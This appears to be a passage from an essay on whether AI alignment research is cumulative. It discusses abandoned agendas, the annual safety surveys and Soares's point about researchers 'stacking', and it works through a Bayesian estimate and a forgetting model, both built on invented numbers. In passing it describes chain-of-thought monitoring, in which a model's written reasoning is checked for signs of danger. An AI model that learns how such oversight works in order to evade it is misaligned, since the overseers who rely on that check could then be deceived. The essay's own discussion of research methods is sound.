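| Concept extrapolation | None |

Of the seven agendas that seem lost when only names are compared, five have a successor with a similar aim. One of these, externalised reasoning oversight, was a plan to have models write out their reasoning in readable language so that people could check it for signs of danger. The 2024 edition lists Anthropic's agenda of that name among those without output. A year later the survey had 17 works on chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks the same kind of written reasoning. The similar aim means that people did not drop the idea, though it doesn't prove that the later researchers used anything from the earlier ones.

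The reviewers also changed their categories in 2025, grouping work less by its leading figures and more by type of solution. An agenda named after a team can disappear from such a list even though the team's members are still doing the same work.

The premise that researchers dropped prominent lines is therefore true only in a loose sense. Many people left agent foundations and impact measures, but others continued each of the four lines examined here, so none is abandoned under the strict definition.

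### Whether later work used the results

Later work did use some of what these lines found. Kusum's theorems need reflective oracles, Overman and Bayati keep the form of the AUP penalty, and the 2025 debate protocol responds to the problem of obfuscated arguments. The argument is easier to defend if it claims that later work used only a small part of these findings, rather than nothing, and that the field has no reliable way of preserving the rest.

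Gavin supports the second half of this claim. He writes that the field has "nearly no ratchet", meaning that almost nothing stops it from slipping back. Researchers lack common knowledge of what everyone is doing and why, what people have abandoned and why, and what has merely changed its name. His complaint is about shared records, not individual papers. A few well-connected specialists could keep using one another's theorems for years without newcomers being able to find those theorems.

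The reasons for stopping are the most useful part of such a record. A newcomer who learns only that work on impact measures declined can't tell whether the formulas fail, whether language models have made them less relevant, or whether the researchers found other jobs. In the first case the newcomer should stay away, and in the last the problem may be worth taking up again. ARC's public list of counterexamples gave contest entrants this kind of information about ELK, but few other research lines have a similar list.

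The annual surveys supply some of the missing record, but they contain errors. Gavin expected the 2023 edition to have more than ten inaccurate claims. After the 2025 edition came out, one research group pointed out that its entry listed three works with working links but invented titles, and cited a critique of the group that did not seem to exist. A newcomer who relied on that entry would have found the group's work but could have wasted time looking for the critique.

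### What Soares means by stacking

In 2023 Soares complained that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack". Researchers stack if a larger team finishes proportionally sooner, so that four times as many people need about a quarter of the time. In his view, able newcomers to alignment tend to pursue their own directions, so they do little to speed up the people already working in the field.

Comparing a small team with a large one over the same period shows whether researchers stack, but finding out whether their work is cumulative requires comparing researchers who have their predecessors' results with researchers who don't.

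The discussion under Soares's post mixed the two. One commenter agreed that researchers do not stack, but meant that they fail to build on existing work. He mostly blamed the nature of the problem, and partly LessWrong's culture. He argued that reinventing an idea is more fun than reading the literature and earns more votes from other users. He said universities force researchers to build on earlier work, because journals will not publish a slightly more elegant reinvention. As an example, he thought the neuroscientist Karl Friston's work on predictive systems could have advanced the field's understanding of agency by several years.

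This comment is better evidence for the argument from abandoned lines than Soares's own complaint, because newcomers who reinvent Friston's ideas are repeating earlier work, while those who choose their own direction may have no use for their predecessors' results. Still, the claim about lost years is hard to check, and the comparison may be too favorable to universities, since a referee can make a paper cite earlier work much more easily than make it build on that work.

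Another commenter thought the situation less bleak than Soares did, partly because they thought some lines had advanced further towards a paradigm and were easier to work on in parallel. Their examples were mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations a trained network performs, and scalable oversight. Several groups worked on each, and both had grown substantially. The commenter knew that Soares disagreed about how valuable these lines were.

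The survey supports the point about size. In 2023 Gavin estimated that about 80 people worked full time on the most ambitious kind of interpretability, and two on Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda. But the number of groups doesn't show whether they use one another's results, and interpretability has changed direction too. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* has a heading for "pragmatic" interpretability, in which researchers solve particular safety problems with light tools and give up on explaining a whole network. The tools it mentions, probing and steering a model's internal activations, come from earlier work in the field, so this change looks more like cumulative work than a fresh start.

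The same commenter suggested that promising directions gain supporters over time, while weak ones may fail to attract them. If someone has pursued an idea for years without persuading anybody to join, one explanation is that the idea is not very productive. That explanation requires people to have looked at the idea before passing it over, and Gavin complains that they often don't know what others have tried. It is also circular if the only evidence that a direction was weak is that nobody followed it.

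The commenter also thought that part of the problem was a fixable failure of coordination, and that it would be a mistake for everybody to invent an alignment strategy from scratch. The commenter's own method is to form an independent view, use it to narrow the options to a few plausible agendas, and rely more on other people's judgement for the final choice. This would help researchers stack because more of them would end up on the same agenda, but it would make progress more cumulative only if they also read what earlier researchers on that agenda had found.

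Finally, the commenter expected AI progress to make the risks clearer and to turn theoretical approaches into practical ones that people can test and improve. Debate partly fits this expectation, since researchers can now train models to play the debate game, which nobody could test on language models in 2018. Impact measures are a counterexample, because language models made the agents that these measures were designed for seem less likely.

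### How often other fields drop their projects

The argument also assumes that a cumulative field would rarely drop research lines and leave their results unused. But dropping projects is normal in other fields. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials never win approval, and nobody concludes that pharmacology fails to build on earlier work. If alignment lines succeeded as rarely as drugs, and independently of one another, the chance that four given lines would all fail would be 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent.

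Results also often go unused. Many physics papers go uncited for years, as the search for "sleeping beauties" (papers that attract attention only long after publication) showed, yet many people see physics as a model of cumulative science.

Neither comparison is very close, because a drug candidate or a single paper is much smaller than a research line, and people probably give up small projects more readily. A fair comparison would follow whole research lines in several fields for the same number of years, using the same definition of abandonment. The annual surveys can't provide that because they cover only AI safety. Until someone makes the comparison, nobody knows whether alignment researchers abandon lines unusually often.

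A supporter of the argument can answer that drug developers learn from their failures. When a compound damages patients' livers, other companies can avoid related compounds. This reply is reasonable, although companies have left many trial results unpublished. It also changes the argument's premise, because the evidence against cumulative progress is now that later researchers don't use the abandoned work, and the number of abandoned lines matters much less.

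The field's youth may also explain some abandoned lines. Researchers who are still looking for the right definition of an agent should expect to discard many definitions, and a line built on a discarded one may end quickly. This explanation gets weaker as the field ages. It would no longer apply if researchers in 2035 were trying definitions that others had rejected in 2015 for reasons written down at the time.

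### Choosing cases because they stopped

The forum list of "approximately abandoned" ideas can't show what share of the field's ideas end up that way, because it leaves out ideas that weren't abandoned. Agent foundations, impact measures, ELK and debate have a similar problem as evidence, because their breaks and declines are part of what makes them interesting cases.

The resulting error can be large. Suppose a field has 70 research lines, of which 10 have stopped and 60 are active. Later work uses results from 3 of the stopped lines and 50 of the active ones. Someone who looks only at the stopped lines finds that 70 per cent of them produced nothing that later work uses, but the figure for the whole field is (7 + 10)/70, or about 24 per cent.

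The annual surveys have the opposite bias and make the field look more continuous than it is. Gavin included an agenda only if he had heard of it and at least one person had recently worked on it. The 2024 edition left out exploratory research without a manifesto, and the 2025 reviewers say they mostly capture work on problems clear enough for a paper. A project that two people tried for six months and never named would be missing from every edition.

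The argument also depends on whether one counts research lines or the people working on them. In 2023 Gavin estimated that about 1,000 people worked full time on adjusting the outputs of current models with methods such as RLHF, and about two worked on mild optimisation, which includes quantilizers. If lines are weighted by the number of people working on them, what happened to quantilizers provides almost no evidence about the field as a whole.

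One could reply that most of those 1,000 people were working on other problems. Debate, ELK and agent foundations were attempts to prepare for AI systems much more capable than their human supervisors, and few other groups were doing this. The cases may well be typical of research on that problem, but the conclusion would then cover only that research and not work on current models.

The best remedy is to choose the cases before knowing what happens to them. Gavin's 2023 list would work well. He wrote that he would check in 2028 whether the agendas had completely turned over again, though he suspected that a couple would survive. Someone could follow every entry until then, including any that are renamed, and check whether later papers depend on its results. After two years, the learning-theoretic agenda, mild optimisation and causal abstractions still had entries under their old names.

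### A calculation with invented probabilities

Bayes' theorem gives a way to measure how much each kind of evidence should change someone's mind. Let C be the hypothesis that alignment research is cumulative and N the hypothesis that it is not, and suppose each starts at 50 per cent. After some evidence E,

P(N | E) = P(E | N) / (P(E | N) + P(E | C)).

All the probabilities that follow are invented. Suppose the probability that researchers abandon a prominent line within ten years is 0.5 in a cumulative field and 0.6 in a non-cumulative one. These figures are close because people also leave for reasons such as money and changing forecasts. Suppose also that if they abandon the line, the probability that later work uses none of its results is 0.2 in a cumulative field and 0.8 in a non-cumulative one.

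| Evidence about one line | Probability if C | Probability if N | Resulting probability of N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned | 0.50 | 0.60 | 55% |
| Abandoned, results unused | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 83% |
| Abandoned, results used | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 23% |

The abandonment of a research line is, by itself, very weak evidence that progress in the field is non-cumulative. It is strong evidence if later work doesn't use the line's results. If the results stay in use, the abandoned line is evidence that the field is cumulative.

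Choosing a line because it stopped has little effect on this calculation. The fact that it stopped is then certain under both hypotheses and drops out, which leaves 0.8 against 0.2 and a probability of 80 per cent if nobody used the results. The greater danger is that people choose lines because everyone forgot them. When a line's results stay in use, people may remember it as the beginning of later work, as happened when part of embedded agency became work on inner alignment. If a line counts as abandoned only when nobody has built on it, its lack of later use is also certain under both hypotheses, so the example provides no evidence.

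An incomplete search also weakens the evidence. Suppose a search for later uses misses them half the time, because they are in forum posts, in unpublished notes or under a new name. The probability of finding no later use of an abandoned line is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 in a cumulative field and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 in a non-cumulative one. If the search finds no use, the probability of N is therefore 64 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for a complete search.

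Four abandoned lines with unused results would raise the probability of N to 99.8 per cent if they were independent, but the four real cases are not fully independent. MIRI's decisions affected several parts of agent foundations at once, and the arrival of capable language models affected both impact measures and experiments on debate. If a single event ended all four lines, the four endings would provide little more evidence for N than one.

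Real research lines can also be partly used. A handful of recent papers depend on reflective oracles, while most of MIRI's other theorems have no known use. Someone who learns this should end up somewhere between the last two rows of the table.

### What forgetting does to the value of another researcher

If the field does forget its results, hiring more people has a smaller lasting effect than it seems to. A simple model shows by how much. Let K be the stock of usable results, n the number of researchers, a the number of usable results that each adds per year, and δ the share of the old stock that the field forgets each year. Then

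Kₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)·Kₜ + a·n.

With a constant number of researchers, the stock rises towards a·n/δ and levels off there, because as much knowledge is then lost each year as is discovered.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 researchers each add half a result a year and the field loses 25 per cent of its usable results each year. The researchers produce 50 results a year, so the stock of usable results can't rise above 50/0.25 = 200. Starting from nothing, they produce 500 results in ten years, but only about 189 are still usable at the end.

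In the long run, one more researcher adds a/δ = 2 results to the stock, however long she works. If the field forgot only 5 per cent a year, she would add 10. Doubling the staff to 200 would double the limit to 400, as would halving the rate of forgetting with the original staff.

Suppose instead that 10 of the original 100 researchers stop producing results. They write down why lines stopped, translate old theorems into current terms, and answer newcomers' questions. The other 90 produce 45 results a year. If this work reduces forgetting from 25 to 20 per cent, the limit becomes 45/0.2 = 225, up from 200. In general, moving a tenth of the staff to this work raises the limit if it reduces the rate of forgetting by more than a tenth.

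In this model, researchers stack perfectly, meaning that twice as many produce twice as much. All losses come from forgetting, so a field could fix the problem Soares described and still lose most of what it learned.

The growth of a field can also hide forgetting. *Methodology* estimates that AI safety grows by about 20 per cent a year. If the number of researchers grows at that rate, the stock of results in the model eventually grows at the same rate, whether the field forgets 5 or 25 per cent of it each year. The difference shows only in the stock per researcher, which settles at a/(0.2 + δ), or 2 results with 5 per cent forgetting and about 1.1 with 25 per cent.

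The length of the annual surveys is an even poorer guide to progress. They contained about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. Growth of 20 per cent would have brought the 2025 total to only 360, so most of that year's increase probably came from a more thorough search, which the reviewers say they carried out. When a commenter objected that a long list misleads people into seeing a lot of progress, technicalities and colleagues kept the list but warned readers that "activity is not the same as progress".

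The model leaves out one of the main benefits of cumulative work, that old results make new ones easier to find. If a researcher's output also rose with the stock, forgetting would reduce future discoveries as well as the present stock. On the other hand, the model counts every forgotten result as a loss, even a formula for a kind of agent that nobody builds. The annual surveys can't supply a value for δ, because they record who is still working on an agenda, not which of its results others still use.
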